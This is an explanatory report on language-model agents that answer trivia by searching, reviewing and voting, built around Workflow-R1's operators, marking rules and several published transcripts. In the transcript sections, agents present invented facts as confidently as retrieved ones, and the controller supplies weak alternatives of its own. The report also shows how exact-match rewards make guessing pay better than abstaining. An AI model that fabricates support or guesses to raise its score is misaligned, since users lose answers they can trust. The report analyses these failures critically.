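# Language-model agents that answer trivia by searching, reviewing and voting: how the loop works and where it goes wrong

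## Trivia questions, language-model agents and how answers are marked

A question-answering agent is a program that uses a language model to answer questions in several steps instead of one. Given a trivia question, it may search the web, draft an answer, send the draft to a reviewer, rewrite it and choose between candidates. Researchers build such agents because a language model on its own gets many facts wrong, and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. The extra steps should catch some of those errors. A user might trust the final answer because a reviewing step approved it, several attempts agreed on it, or a source outside the model supports it. Trivia questions are convenient for testing how good these reasons are, because the answers are only a few words long and the correct ones are already known.

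### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given the question "In 1990 who faced banners saying Goodbye Pineapple Face?", it continues with a likely reply. The correct answer is Manuel Noriega, the military ruler of Panama, who surrendered to American forces in January 1990 and whose pockmarked skin had earned him the nickname. If the training text contained enough about Noriega, the model can produce his name without searching. In this report, model memory means whatever a model can state from its training without looking anything up. Its weakness is that the reply "Manuel Noriega" looks the same whether the model learned it from thousands of newspaper articles or guessed it.

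An agent is a language model inside a program that can act on the model's output. When the model writes a specially marked line, such as a request to search for the words on the banners, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. *Workflow-R1* (Kong, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent and uses the pineapple question as one of its worked examples. The agent can call named, reusable steps known as operators. Search queries a search engine, Review has a language model criticise a draft, and there are half a dozen more. The sequence of calls from question to answer is the workflow. A short workflow for the pineapple question would be to search for the words on the banners, review the name that turns up, and answer.

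In Workflow-R1, a model called the controller reads each result before it picks the next operator or gives the final answer. In many earlier systems, a model writes the whole workflow as computer code before the first operator runs, so a useless search result cannot change what happens next. Workflow-R1 also uses a second model, the executor, to do the work inside operators such as Review. Kong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the controller and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as the executor. Both are freely downloadable 2024 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and "7B" and "32B" give their size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the printed examples, Search gives the controller a list of titles and snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each result, but not the web pages themselves.

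Workflow-R1 builds on methods published a few years earlier. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues published ReAct, which prompts a model to reason, take an action such as a Wikipedia lookup, read the result and repeat. Workflow-R1 keeps that cycle. The same year, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency, which samples several answers to one question from one model and keeps the most frequent. In 2023 Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a single model drafts a reply, criticises it and uses the criticism to rewrite it. Workflow-R1 turns sampling, criticising and rewriting into separate operators. It uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward, to train the controller to choose among them.

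### The seven question sets

Kong and colleagues tested their agent on seven public sets, with 51,713 test questions in all. Three of the sets mostly contain questions that need one fact, like the one about the banners. The other four contain "multi-hop" questions, which need several linked facts. One published example, in its original wording, is "Which film has the director died earlier, Miracle Of Marcelino or The Accompanist?" An agent has to find each film's director, find when each director died, and compare the dates, and a mistake at any step can make the answer wrong.

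| Set | Facts needed | Where the questions come from | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | one | queries that people typed into Google | 3,610 |
| TriviaQA | one | quiz questions by trivia enthusiasts | 11,313 |
| PopQA | one | templates filled from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with many obscure subjects | 14,267 |
| HotpotQA | several | crowd workers who wrote questions from linked Wikipedia pages | 7,405 |
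| 2WikiMultiHopQA | several | templates that join facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata | 12,576 |
| MuSiQue | several | one-fact questions chained into longer ones | 2,417 |
| Bamboogle | several | two-step questions that researchers wrote by hand to defeat a search engine | 125 |

Linking facts is much harder for a small model than recalling a single well-known fact. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered directly, with no operators and no written reasoning, it got 47.1% of TriviaQA questions right and 6.3% of MuSiQue questions. Single facts can also be hard to recall if they are obscure, and the same model got only 13.3% of PopQA questions right.

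Two features of the test affect how to interpret its results. The controller was trained on 10,000 questions, all from NQ and HotpotQA, so only the other five sets show whether what it learned carries over to unfamiliar styles of question. The average that Kong and colleagues report also counts each set equally, so Bamboogle's 125 questions have as much influence as PopQA's 14,267. On Bamboogle, Workflow-R1 without search scored 47.2% and AFlow, a rival that fixes its workflow in advance, scored 50.4%, a difference of four questions.

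### Rules for marking

The usual rule for all seven sets is exact match. The marking program first normalises the agent's answer and the accepted answer, usually by putting both in lower case and removing punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". The agent then scores 1 if the two strings are identical and 0 otherwise. The score for a set is the average over its questions.

Most facts have more than one correct wording, so a question often comes with a list of accepted aliases, and matching any of them is enough. The list for the pineapple question includes "Manuel Antonio Noriega Moreno" and the misspelling "Manuel Noreiga". Some lists omit reasonable answers, however. Another question in *Workflow-R1* is what the "Kevin Scale" would be called if it were named after its originator's first name. "Kevin" is a misprint for "Kelvin", the temperature scale named after William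 Thomson, Lord Kelvin. The only accepted answer is "William Scale", so an agent that notices the misprint, identifies Thomson and answers "William" scores 0 even though it has solved the problem.

A more lenient rule, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. Let P be the share of words in the agent's answer that also occur in the accepted answer, and R the share of words in the accepted answer that also occur in the agent's. Then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). For "William", P is 1 and R is one half, so F1 is 0.67. The two rules score several replies to the Kelvin question as follows.

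| Reply | Correct? | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the William scale. | yes | 1 | 1.00 |
| William | yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| It would have been called the William scale | yes | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kelvin scale | no | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, partial credit gives a wrong answer in the right form a higher score than a correct answer in a full sentence. Exact match gives the wrong answer no credit, but it also penalizes wordy answers, so part of an apparent gain in knowledge can come from shorter answers. The controller's prompt in Workflow-R1 asks for a final answer of "only a few words or a short phrase", which suits exact match.

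Exact match also scores only the final answer, so an agent can get full marks with false facts. Ladislao Vajda, who directed *Miracle of Marcelino*, died in 1965, and Claude Miller, who directed *The Accompanist*, died in 2012. An agent asked to compare the directors' dates of death could credit both films to the wrong people and invent both dates, yet still name the right film about half the time, and each of those answers would score 1. Questions that offer a choice of two are common in 2WikiMultiHopQA, which may partly explain why the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answering directly, scored 18.4% there and only 5.1% on TriviaQA, where the questions required linking fewer facts but didn't offer a choice of answers.

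Training uses the same exact-match rule. The controller makes eight complete attempts, or rollouts, at each training question. The reward for each attempt is its exact-match score, minus 0.5 if its formatting tags are in the wrong order or minus 1 if a tag is missing. It doesn't depend on the evidence for the answer, so a lucky guess can earn as much as a well-supported answer. Training then makes the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Every step in an attempt receives the same credit, so if the final answer is correct, a search that found the right name gets no more credit than a review that almost replaced it with a wrong one.

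Newer tests often use a language model to mark replies. The model reads the question, the reply and the reference answer, then decides whether the reply matches the reference, so it can accept "William". *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a set of questions on which web search returns conflicting or unhelpful results, used GPT-4o mini to label each reply "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Two of the researchers checked the labels by marking 100 replies themselves and settling their disagreements, and the model's labels agreed with theirs on 98%. That is accurate enough to separate a good system from a poor one, but not to rank two systems that are a point apart. Comparing a reply with a reference answer also doesn't show whether the agent had grounds for its reply.

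The label "not attempted" covers abstention, which means declining to answer because the evidence does not support any answer well enough. Under exact match, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a confident error, so an agent designed only to maximize its score should always guess. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of *SimpleQA Verified*, a test of 1,000 factual questions that Google refined from an earlier OpenAI set. Given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. The number of correct answers therefore depended on how readily a model guessed as well as on what it could recall. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling every model that there is no penalty for a wrong answer, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1% among the models it retested.

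Google's own scoring of SimpleQA Verified deals with the problem differently. It uses the harmonic mean of the proportion of all questions answered correctly and the proportion of attempted questions answered correctly. Confusingly, this figure is also called F1, though it doesn't measure shared words. A model that attempts 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 480 right has proportions of 0.48 and 0.80, and an F1 of 0.60. One that guesses at all 1,000 and gets 560 right has an F1 of 0.56. The first model therefore ranks higher on Google's figure but lower on Epoch AI's simple count.

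### The strongest search agents in late 2026

SimpleQA Verified tests what models remember, because they answer without searching. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led it with an F1 score, as Google defines it, of 55.6 out of 100, so even the best models that year missed a large share of obscure facts. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on AA-Omniscience, a similar measure of factual knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

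BrowseComp is a better test for agents that search. LLM Stats' *BrowseComp Long Context 256k* describes its questions as having obscure answers that are short and easy to check, with the evidence scattered across the open web. They are far harder to look up than the question about the banners. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5, each at its best setting. Teams of agents do slightly better. Steel.dev, which keeps a public ranking, lists 92.2% for four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol working in parallel and 93.3% for a multi-agent version of Claude Mythos 5. The order at the top means little. When OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, ran Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching, it measured 89.0%, with a 95% range from 86.2% to 91.3%. That range is wider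 than the gap between the highest and lowest of OpenAI's four figures.

Workflow-R1 with search averaged 50.7% by exact match on its seven sets. The two percentages are not comparable, because the questions and the marking differ, but the gap between the systems is real and has several causes. One is the strength of the executor. When Kong and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with the much larger DeepSeek V3.2 and kept the same list of operators, the average score of their agent without search rose from 33.1% to 50.0%. Size alone does not explain the gap. Steel.dev lists AREX-2, an open research agent from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, at 84.0% on BrowseComp. AREX-2 has 27 billion parameters, fewer than Workflow-R1's executor, but it starts from a much newer model and can take up to 1,500 turns per question, while Workflow-R1 stops at 20 operator calls.

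## How a question passes through the loop, operator by operator

Five of the eight operators in Workflow-R1 come from AFlow, an earlier system for building agents automatically (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, *AFlow*, 2024). AFlow fixes the whole workflow before receiving the first test question, while Workflow-R1 chooses operators one at a time as it answers each question.

### AFlow: a workflow written in advance

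In AFlow, a workflow is a Python program that calls language models, and the same program handles every question in a set. The best program AFlow found for HotpotQA, the set of linked questions from Wikipedia, calls AnswerGenerate three times. It passes the three answers, without their reasoning, to ScEnsemble, which picks one. Custom then cuts the chosen answer down to a name or short phrase. This last step adds no knowledge, but Zhang and colleagues point out that formatting, like reasoning, affects question-answering scores.

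AFlow finds such programs with a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of options by trying the promising ones and recording how each turns out. Each node in AFlow's tree is a complete workflow.

1. AFlow starts with a template that contains a single model call. It runs the template five times on a fifth of the questions and keeps the questions on which the scores vary most.
2. It chooses a workflow to improve, from the best three so far and the original template.
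3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that writes the code, receives the chosen workflow, a record of earlier changes to it and their effects, and logs of its answers beside the expected ones. It makes one change to the code or the prompts.
4. AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the selected questions and averages the scores.
5. It stores the change and its effect with the parent workflow, then returns to step 2. It stops after 20 rounds, or sooner if the best three workflows stay the same for five rounds.

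The choice in step 2 is random but weighted towards high scores. With n workflows to choose from, the probability of choosing workflow i is

P(i) = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

where sᵢ is the score of workflow i and s_max is the best score. The first term gives every workflow an equal chance, and the second favours the leaders. The main text sets α to 0.4 and λ to 0.2. If three workflows scored 55, 53 and 49 points out of 100, AFlow would choose them with probabilities of about 59%, 30% and 11%. A weak workflow therefore still gets an occasional chance, which helps the search to escape from a design that no single change can improve.

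AFlow measures each change instead of relying on the reason given for it, and a log of its search on competition mathematics problems shows why. In three rounds, Claude added ScEnsemble to the same workflow, which had scored 52.4%, and each time gave almost the same reason, that choosing among several solutions would make the answer more reliable. The three new workflows scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. An operator's value evidently depends on the code and prompts around it, and perhaps partly on chance.

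ScoreFlow, the system Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Score-Flow*, uses a small model to write a new program for each question instead of one for the whole set, so a hard question can get a longer workflow than an easy one. The model still finishes the program before any operator runs.

Kong and colleagues call this limitation the "Static Execution Trap". The name slightly overstates the problem, because a program can contain conditions that react to intermediate results. *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) includes an AFlow-style program for multiple-choice questions that does this. It collects five answers, has ScEnsemble pick one and sends that answer to a reviewing step. If the reviewed text does not begin with "Answer: Option", the program discards it and asks a model to answer the question from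 scratch in the right format. The ensemble's choice can therefore be lost to a formatting error. The program can react only to conditions that its writer anticipated, and this one checks the answer's format, not whether it is true. To handle the misspelling in the "Kevin Scale" question, the writer would have had to anticipate that search results might be about a different word from the one in the query.

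### Workflow-R1: one operator at a time

Workflow-R1's controller works in turns rather than writing a program. It receives the question, a list of operators and a set of instructions. In each turn, it writes its reasoning between "think" tags, then either calls an operator or finishes. To call an operator, it writes the operator's name and input between "tool" tags. The surrounding software runs the operator and returns the result between "info" tags. The controller reads that result, along with everything earlier in the attempt, and starts its next turn. To finish, it writes a reply between "answer" tags.

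The controller writes its calls in ordinary language. To search, for example, it writes "Search:" followed by a query. Kong and colleagues chose this format so that the controller doesn't have to get exact syntax right or keep track of variables, as it would in code. They argue that this makes the task easier to learn, and they trained the controller without first showing it examples of good workflows.

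The controller can still get the tags wrong. If it writes something that is neither a valid call nor a valid answer, the software returns a warning that begins "WARNING!!! I did not follow the required format" and restates the rules. The warning is in the first person, as if the controller had written it. The controller can then try again in its next turn.

The prompt limits the controller to 20 operator calls, with an instruction to plan accordingly. Under the heading "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION", it forbids settling for simple, single-step calls and requires the controller to "aggressively explore diverse, complex, and unconventional combinations of operators". It calls "passive, lazy, or simplistic strategies" unacceptable and describes the effects of combining operators as "magical". Elsewhere, it allows the controller to use an operator "if needed". These instructions conflict for an easy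 question, which may need only a single search.

Extra calls bring the controller no extra reward, so the reward does not resolve the conflict in favour of complexity. The eight transcripts that Kong and colleagues published contain between three and eight calls each, well below the limit. The instruction may still matter early in training, when the controller has to try unfamiliar operators before it can learn that they help. Because the prompt encourages extra steps anyway, a call to Review in a transcript is weak evidence that the controller had found a reason for doubt.

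The stopping instructions are equally one-sided. The controller should answer once it is "truly certain" and otherwise keep gathering information. The prompt includes no option to abstain and no instructions for what to do if the question is still unresolved after 20 calls.

### What each operator receives and returns

Search uses a search engine that Kong and colleagues do not name, and the executor carries out the other seven operators. The prompt lists "an advanced LLM" for AnswerGenerate and MultiAnswerGenerate and "an LLM" for the rest, but the same executor runs them all.

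| Operator | Receives | Returns | Does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerGenerate | a question | reasoning and a short answer | search results or earlier drafts |
| MultiAnswerGenerate | a question | three separate answers | search results or earlier drafts |
| Custom | a task and instructions, both written by the controller | whatever text the instructions ask for | anything the controller leaves out, or access to the web |
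| PromptOptimizer | a question | reasoning and a reworded question | search results that might clarify the question |
| Review | the question and a draft answer | written criticism | search results or the origin of the draft |
| Revise | the question, a draft and criticism of it | reasoning and a new draft | search results that could confirm or refute the criticism |
| ScEnsemble | the question and at least two candidate answers | reasoning and one of the candidates | search results or the origin of each candidate |
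| Search | a query | titles and snippets, usually four or five | the original question, unless the query repeats it |

The last column follows from how the calls work. The controller keeps the full transcript of the attempt, but an operator receives only the text the controller puts into the call. Kong and colleagues do not print the prompts that the executor reads, so the table is based on the format of the calls and the published results. AFlow's printed code is consistent with this account. It builds the Review prompt from the question and the draft, and the Revise prompt from the question, the draft and the criticism.

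The controller could work around these gaps by copying snippets into its calls, since Custom accepts any text and the draft sent to Review can include quotations. It never does so in the eight published transcripts. The weaker 7B controller therefore reads the evidence, while the 32B executor judges the draft from memory. When Review rejects an answer that the snippets support, the controller has to choose between the larger model's verdict and the retrieved text.

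Another problem with Search is that its extracts often break off mid-sentence, and Workflow-R1 has no operator that opens a page. A result can therefore come from a page that has the answer without including the answer itself. For the pineapple question, the first result was a quiz page that repeated the question word for word but hid the answer behind a "Show Answer" button.

AnswerGenerate and MultiAnswerGenerate both draw on the executor's memory, but MultiAnswerGenerate runs the same question three times and returns all three answers so the controller can check whether they agree. In the published examples, it leaves out the reasoning behind them. Three identical answers show that the executor is consistent, but they could all share the same error because they come from one model with one set of training data.

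Custom is the most flexible operator and the easiest to misread. According to its description, a model "can accomplish virtually anything you need", but the model has no search tool. In one transcript, the controller sent Custom an instruction to search for the director of a film. The executor generated an answer from memory, worded as confidently as a search result might have been, with no indication that it was recalled.

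Review returns prose, with no score or field marking the answer correct or incorrect, so the controller has to work out from the wording whether the reviewer objects to the fact or only to how the answer is phrased. Revise then writes a new draft from the criticism. Because Revise is a separate call, the controller can ignore the criticism or search again before acting on it. ScoreFlow combines the two in its Review operator, which takes a draft and returns a rewritten one, so a mistaken objection can replace a correct answer in a single step.

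AFlow's wider list of operators includes two that a trivia agent lacks. For programming problems, AFlow can use Test, which runs a proposed solution against test cases and reports the ones that fail. For mathematics, it can use Programmer, which writes and runs Python code. Both return the result of running code rather than a model's judgment of the answer. A claim about Manuel Noriega can't be checked this way. In the search version of Workflow-R1, only Search brings in information from outside a language model, and the version without Search has no operator that does so.

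### How ScEnsemble chooses an answer

The "Sc" in ScEnsemble stands for self-consistency, a method that originally picked the most common of several sampled answers. In AFlow's code, ScEnsemble uses a language model to choose the answer instead.

The code labels the candidates A, B, C and so on, sends the model the question with the labelled list, and asks for a single letter. It removes any stray spaces from the reply, capitalizes the letter and returns the matching candidate word for word. The model therefore cannot correct a candidate, combine two of them or reject them all. If it returns no letter, or one that matches no candidate, the lookup fails with an error.

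The code never counts anything. Whether the choice resembles a vote depends on the model's instructions, which differ even between systems that use the same name for the operator. *MASPOB* (2026), which describes a method for improving the prompts of such agents, includes a version with instructions to find the most frequent answer and return its letter, so the model has to count by reading. ScoreFlow's description of ScEnsemble calls for the "best" solution and does not mention frequency. Workflow-R1's description combines the two ideas: the operator selects "the best answer" through "self-consistency ensemble selection".

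The way the final answer is chosen can change the result. Suppose five attempts at the "Kevin Scale" question produce the answers "William scale", "William", "it would be William", "Kelvin scale" and "Kelvin scale". A program that counts identical strings picks "Kelvin scale", with two votes out of five. An advantage of using a model to find the most frequent answer is that it may treat the first three as the same and pick one of them. A model told to pick the best answer could choose "William scale" even if only one attempt had produced it, but it could just as easily reject a correct majority for a single wrong answer that sounds more plausible.

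AFlow's program for HotpotQA comes closer to a vote, because it passes ScEnsemble the three answers without the question. The model can judge the answers by little except how often each one occurs and how plausible it looks by itself. Workflow-R1 always includes the question, and in its transcripts the executor discusses the merits of each option without mentioning how many attempts produced it.

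There are often no votes to count, because the search version of Workflow-R1 drops MultiAnswerGenerate, the operator that produces several answers at once, to make room for Search. It keeps ScEnsemble, which requires at least two candidates, so the controller has to find them elsewhere. It could call AnswerGenerate several times, but in the published transcripts from the search version it writes the list itself. For the pineapple question, one candidate came from the search results and the other, Margaret Thatcher, came from a reviewer's objection. In another transcript, the controller made up two alternatives to the answer it already favoured.

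A list of this kind contains each answer once, however strong or weak its support. Noriega's name appeared in several search results and Thatcher's in none, but they had equal standing on the list. ScEnsemble then acts as a second reviewer that has to pick one answer. Its choice reflects which candidate the executor rates as more plausible, not how often independent attempts reach the same answer. The controller can also influence the result by choosing weak alternatives, since ScEnsemble doesn't receive the answers the controller left out.

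### The "Kevin Scale" question, call by call

The published transcript for the "Kevin Scale" question contains three calls. It is a useful example because the question misprints "Kelvin" as "Kevin", and no operator is designed to detect mistakes in questions.

The controller first wrote that it needed to understand "who Kevin Scale is", as though the phrase might be a person's name. It then searched for "What is Kevin Scale and what does it refer to?" The search engine returned five results, all about the Kelvin temperature scale. None of the titles or snippets contained the word "Kevin". The engine had in effect corrected the spelling without showing a notice.

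At this point the controller had the clue it needed but dismissed it. It wrote that the results gave no direct information about the Kevin Scale and that the Kelvin scale "might be a misinterpretation of the query". It treated the mismatch as an error in the search results instead of in the question. It then called PromptOptimizer, which is meant for ambiguous questions, and passed on the original wording, still misspelled.

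The executor received only that wording. It replied that the Kevin Scale did not seem to be a known scientific concept and might be fictional or misnamed. To explain the question, it imagined an inventor called John Kevin, whose scale would become the John scale. Its reworded version asked what "the concept currently known as Kevin Scale" would be called if it had its originator's first name. This version was longer but no clearer, and it kept the misspelling. The five results about Kelvin would probably have helped, but the controller had not included them in the call.

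The controller's output stated that the Kevin Scale was still unidentified. It then searched for "What is Kevin Scale and who is the originator?" The query repeated the misspelling, but asking for the originator returned more useful results. One snippet described Lord Kelvin as the 19th-century scientist who first proposed the scale. Another identified the inventor as "William Thomson, also known as Lord Kelvin" and gave the date as 1848. Two other results also contained Thomson's full name.

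In its last turn, the controller wrote that the scale was named after Lord Kelvin, whose first name was William, and that it would therefore have been the William Scale. It gave "William Scale" as its final answer, which matches the accepted answer. It switched from "Kevin" to "Kelvin" without ever stating that "Kevin" was a misspelling.

The snippets establish that William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, proposed the Kelvin scale, but not that "Kevin" in the question means Kelvin. The controller inferred that because both sets of search results were all about the Kelvin scale. The inference was reasonable, since the question also mentions a scale and an originator, but it depended largely on the search engine's tolerance of spelling mistakes. With an engine that matched only exact words, the controller might have had only the executor's invented John Kevin to go on.

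PromptOptimizer had little visible effect in the transcript. The second query added the word "originator", but the question already contained that word, and the controller's first turn had listed the originator as something to find out. Only a rerun without the PromptOptimizer call could show whether it had any effect.

The controller did not send its answer to Review. If it had, the executor would have received the misspelt question and the draft "William Scale", without the snippets that connect them. The executor had just failed to recognise the Kevin Scale, so it might well have rejected the correct answer.

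### The loop in pseudocode

The outline below covers both versions of Workflow-R1. Kong and colleagues do not specify whether a format warning counts as one of the 20 calls, or what happens if the controller tries to make a 21st. In the outline, a warning counts as a call, and trying to make a 21st ends the attempt without an answer.

```
transcript = instructions + operator descriptions + question
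calls = 0

repeat:
    turn = controller(transcript)        # reasoning, then one action
    add turn to transcript

    if turn holds a valid final answer:
        return that answer

    if calls == 20:
        return no answer

    if turn holds a valid operator call:
        name, input = read the call

        if name is Search:
            result = titles and snippets for input

        else if name is ScEnsemble and input has fewer than 2 candidates:
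            result = request for more candidates

        else if name is MultiAnswerGenerate:
            result = three separate answers from executor(input)

        else:
            result = executor(prompt for name, input)

# input only, not the transcript
    else:
        result = format warning

    calls = calls + 1
    add result to transcript
```

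## What the published transcripts show

The "Kevin Scale" attempt is one of eight that Kong and colleagues published. The other seven contain 29 operator calls in total. Three of these attempts come from the version of Workflow-R1 that can search and four from the version that cannot. All seven end in an accepted answer, but many of the intermediate steps are wrong, and the final scores don't reflect this. In the tables below, the leading answer is the one that the controller's reasoning favours after each call, and the last column shows a rating of the support for that answer at that point.

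### "Goodbye Pineapple Face": Review rejects a correct answer

| Call | Result | Leading answer afterwards | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, using the question as the query | a quiz page with a hidden answer, a biography of Noriega and three pages on food or farming | Noriega | weak, because the biography's snippet lacks the nickname |
| Review of "Manuel Noriega" | a rejection that suggests Margaret Thatcher | Thatcher | none |
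| Search, with the query slightly reworded | five results about Noriega, three of them with the nickname | undecided | strong for Noriega, none for Thatcher |
| ScEnsemble, with both names | Noriega, as "slightly more plausible" | Noriega | strong, from the second search |

Review rejected Noriega on the false grounds that the term "Pineapple Face" is not commonly associated with him. Panamanians themselves called him "Old Pineapple Face", according to ADST's *The Last Hurrah of Old Pineapple Face* (2015), a page from an American archive of interviews with diplomats. Review's own suggestion, Thatcher, was weaker. She left office in November 1990, which makes her a natural guess for a "goodbye" that year, but the same sentence in Review's output included the caveat that it knew of no such banners aimed at her. Review also gave her the nickname "Dagwood Bumface", which appears to be made up.

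In response to the objection, the controller wrote that its guess had been incorrect and that it would now look for the banners in connection with Thatcher, but its next query left her name out. This was probably lucky, since a query containing "Margaret Thatcher" would have tended to return pages about her. All five results were about Noriega. According to one, he had sued the makers of the video game *Call of Duty* for portraying him as a "kidnapper, murderer and old pineapple face".

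The search results had now refuted Review's main factual claim, but the controller did not drop it. It noted the strong link between the nickname and Noriega, then wrote that the feedback and the search results both suggested a different context, "possibly related to Margaret Thatcher", although none of the results mentioned her.

ScEnsemble then picked the right man, but based on incorrect history. The executor wrote that Noriega was arrested in 1989 and went first to France and later to the United States. He actually surrendered on 3 January 1990 and arrived in Miami the next day, according to HISTORY.com's *Panamanian dictator Manuel Noriega surrenders to U.S.* (2009). He did not go to France until 2010. The year is the best clue in the question after the nickname, and the executor missed it by misdating the arrest. The executor called both options "speculative". The controller described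 the verdict as "collective wisdom", although it came from one model comparing two names.

The nickname and the date are enough to identify Noriega, but the banners are harder to document. The Los Angeles Times' *The Surrender of Noriega* (1990) describes fireworks, cheering and people banging pots in Panama City on the night he gave himself up. It doesn't mention banners, so the quiz question is the only source here for that detail.

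### "Some Like It Hot" and "The Accompanist": guesses fill the gaps in the search results

Another question is which well-known event the characters played by Tony Curtis and Jack Lemmon witness in *Some Like It Hot* before they flee to Miami dressed as women. The answer is the St. Valentine's Day Massacre of 1929, in which gunmen killed seven men in a Chicago garage. The film stages its own version of the killings.

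| Call | Result | Leading answer afterwards | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, using the question as the query | four results about the film or its stage version, one of which mentions "a mob hit" | an unnamed mob hit | good, but incomplete |
| Search for the name of the mob hit | four more results, none with the name | St. Valentine's Day Massacre | the controller's memory |
| ScEnsemble, with three candidates | St. Valentine's Day Massacre | the same | the memory of both models |

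The search results are on the right topic but do not contain the answer. The controller supplied the correct answer from memory and wrote that it was choosing the most plausible event. It then called ScEnsemble to "be certain", passing it the massacre and two alternatives of its own, "Chicago Massacre" and "Chicago Mob Hit".

Both candidate phrases could describe the St. Valentine's Day Massacre, so ScEnsemble could hardly have picked a different event. The executor chose the first partly for its "specificity", which concerns only the wording. It also said that the film takes place in the 1920s, during Prohibition, which fits the massacre. The controller had used only two of its 20 calls, and it could have tested its guess much better by searching for the massacre together with the film's title.

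Another question asks which film's director died earlier, *Miracle of Marcelino* or *The Accompanist*. The agent went wrong at the same point, when a search returned nothing useful.

| Call | Result | Leading answer afterwards | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the death of the first film's director | Ladislao Vajda directed it; László Vajda lived from 1906 to 1965 | none yet, but Vajda died in 1965 | good |
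| Search for the death of the second film's director | obituaries of accompanists and of the conductor James Levine | none yet | none |
| Custom, with an instruction to search | Patrice Leconte, still alive in 2023 | *Miracle of Marcelino* | good for Vajda, false for Leconte |

In the first half, the controller correctly combined the results for Ladislao and László, the Spanish and Hungarian forms of one man's first name. In the second half, its query did not mention that *The Accompanist* was a film, and the search engine treated "accompanist" as an occupation. The controller then used Custom, which has no web access, instead of adding the word "film" and searching again. The executor named Patrice Leconte as the director, but the film was directed by Claude Miller, who died in April 2012.

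The answer was still correct because Vajda died in 1965 and *The Accompanist* came out in 1992, so its director had almost certainly outlived him. The release date alone would have been enough to answer the question. If Vajda had died in 2015, the same mistake would have produced the wrong answer, because Miller was dead by then but the agent treated the film's director as still alive.

### Asher's father: nine refusals and a guess

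"Who is the father of Asher?" took the version without search eight calls, the most in any of the transcripts.

| Call | Result | Leading answer afterwards | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AnswerGenerate | not enough information | none | none |
| 2. Custom, asking for details about Asher | not possible without knowing which Asher | none | none |
| 3. MultiAnswerGenerate | not enough information, three times | none | none |
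| 4. Custom, in the same words as call 2 | not possible without knowing which Asher | none | none |
| 5. PromptOptimizer | "Who is the father of the individual named Asher?" | none | none |
| 6. MultiAnswerGenerate, with the new wording | cannot be determined, three times | none | none |
| 7. Custom, in the same words again | the father "could be named Jacob" | Jacob, tentatively | a guess with a bad reason |
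| 8. Review of "Jacob" | correct, because the Bible lists Asher among Jacob's twelve sons | Jacob | the executor's memory, with a true reason |

The refusals were defensible, since many people are called Asher and the question does not specify one. In call 5, the executor had mentioned that Asher might be a figure from history or literature, so the controller could then have asked about the biblical Asher. Instead, it sent the same request to Custom a third time, and the executor guessed. The wording had not changed, so the different reply came from the randomness in how a language model picks its words. The executor attributed the name Jacob to "traditional Hebrew naming conventions", but no naming convention can establish who someone's father was.

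Review then replaced this reason with a true one. The executor evidently had the fact in memory but produced it only when the call contained Jacob's name. This is the strongest case for Review in the seven transcripts. It would be stronger if the controller had also tried a wrong name, such as Isaac, and Review had rejected it.

By call 7 the executor had declined to answer nine times and named Jacob once, so a vote for the most frequent reply would have produced an abstention. The controller instead carried on, because it is prompted to continue until it is certain and because a refusal scores 0 in training.

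### Cleophis's husband: two mistaken identities

"Where was the place of burial of Cleophis's husband?" has a stranger route to its accepted answer, Alexandria.

| Call | Result | Leading answer afterwards | Support for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerGenerate | not specified | none | none |
| Custom | Cleophis was Cleopatra Selene II, and her husband, Juba II, lies somewhere in Mauretania | Mauretania | none, because she is the wrong woman |
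| ScEnsemble, with one candidate | a request for more candidates | Mauretania | none |
| MultiAnswerGenerate | insufficient information, three times in two wordings | Mauretania | none |
| Review of "Mauretania, Algeria and Morocco" | a rejection that mentions Cleopatra, Mark Antony and Alexandria | Alexandria | none, because she is again the wrong woman |

Cleophis was a queen of the Assacani, a people who lived in and around the Swat valley in what is now Pakistan. She surrendered the city of Massaga to Alexander the Great in 326 BC, more than 250 years before Cleopatra was born. The executor misidentified her first as Cleopatra's daughter and then as Cleopatra herself. Only the controller received both identifications, and its output did not mention the difference.

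The dataset almost certainly linked Cleophis to Alexander the Great, and Alexander to Alexandria. The second link is sound. Ratha Tep, writing for History.com, quotes the ancient geographer Strabo as saying that Ptolemy, one of Alexander's generals, took the body and "laid it to rest in Alexandria". The first link is a legend. Some Roman-era writers claimed that Cleophis had a son by Alexander, but modern historians dismiss the story, which in any case describes an affair, not a marriage. The question therefore has a false premise, and an agent that looked up Cleophis carefully would have good reason to say so, but exact match would score that reply 0.

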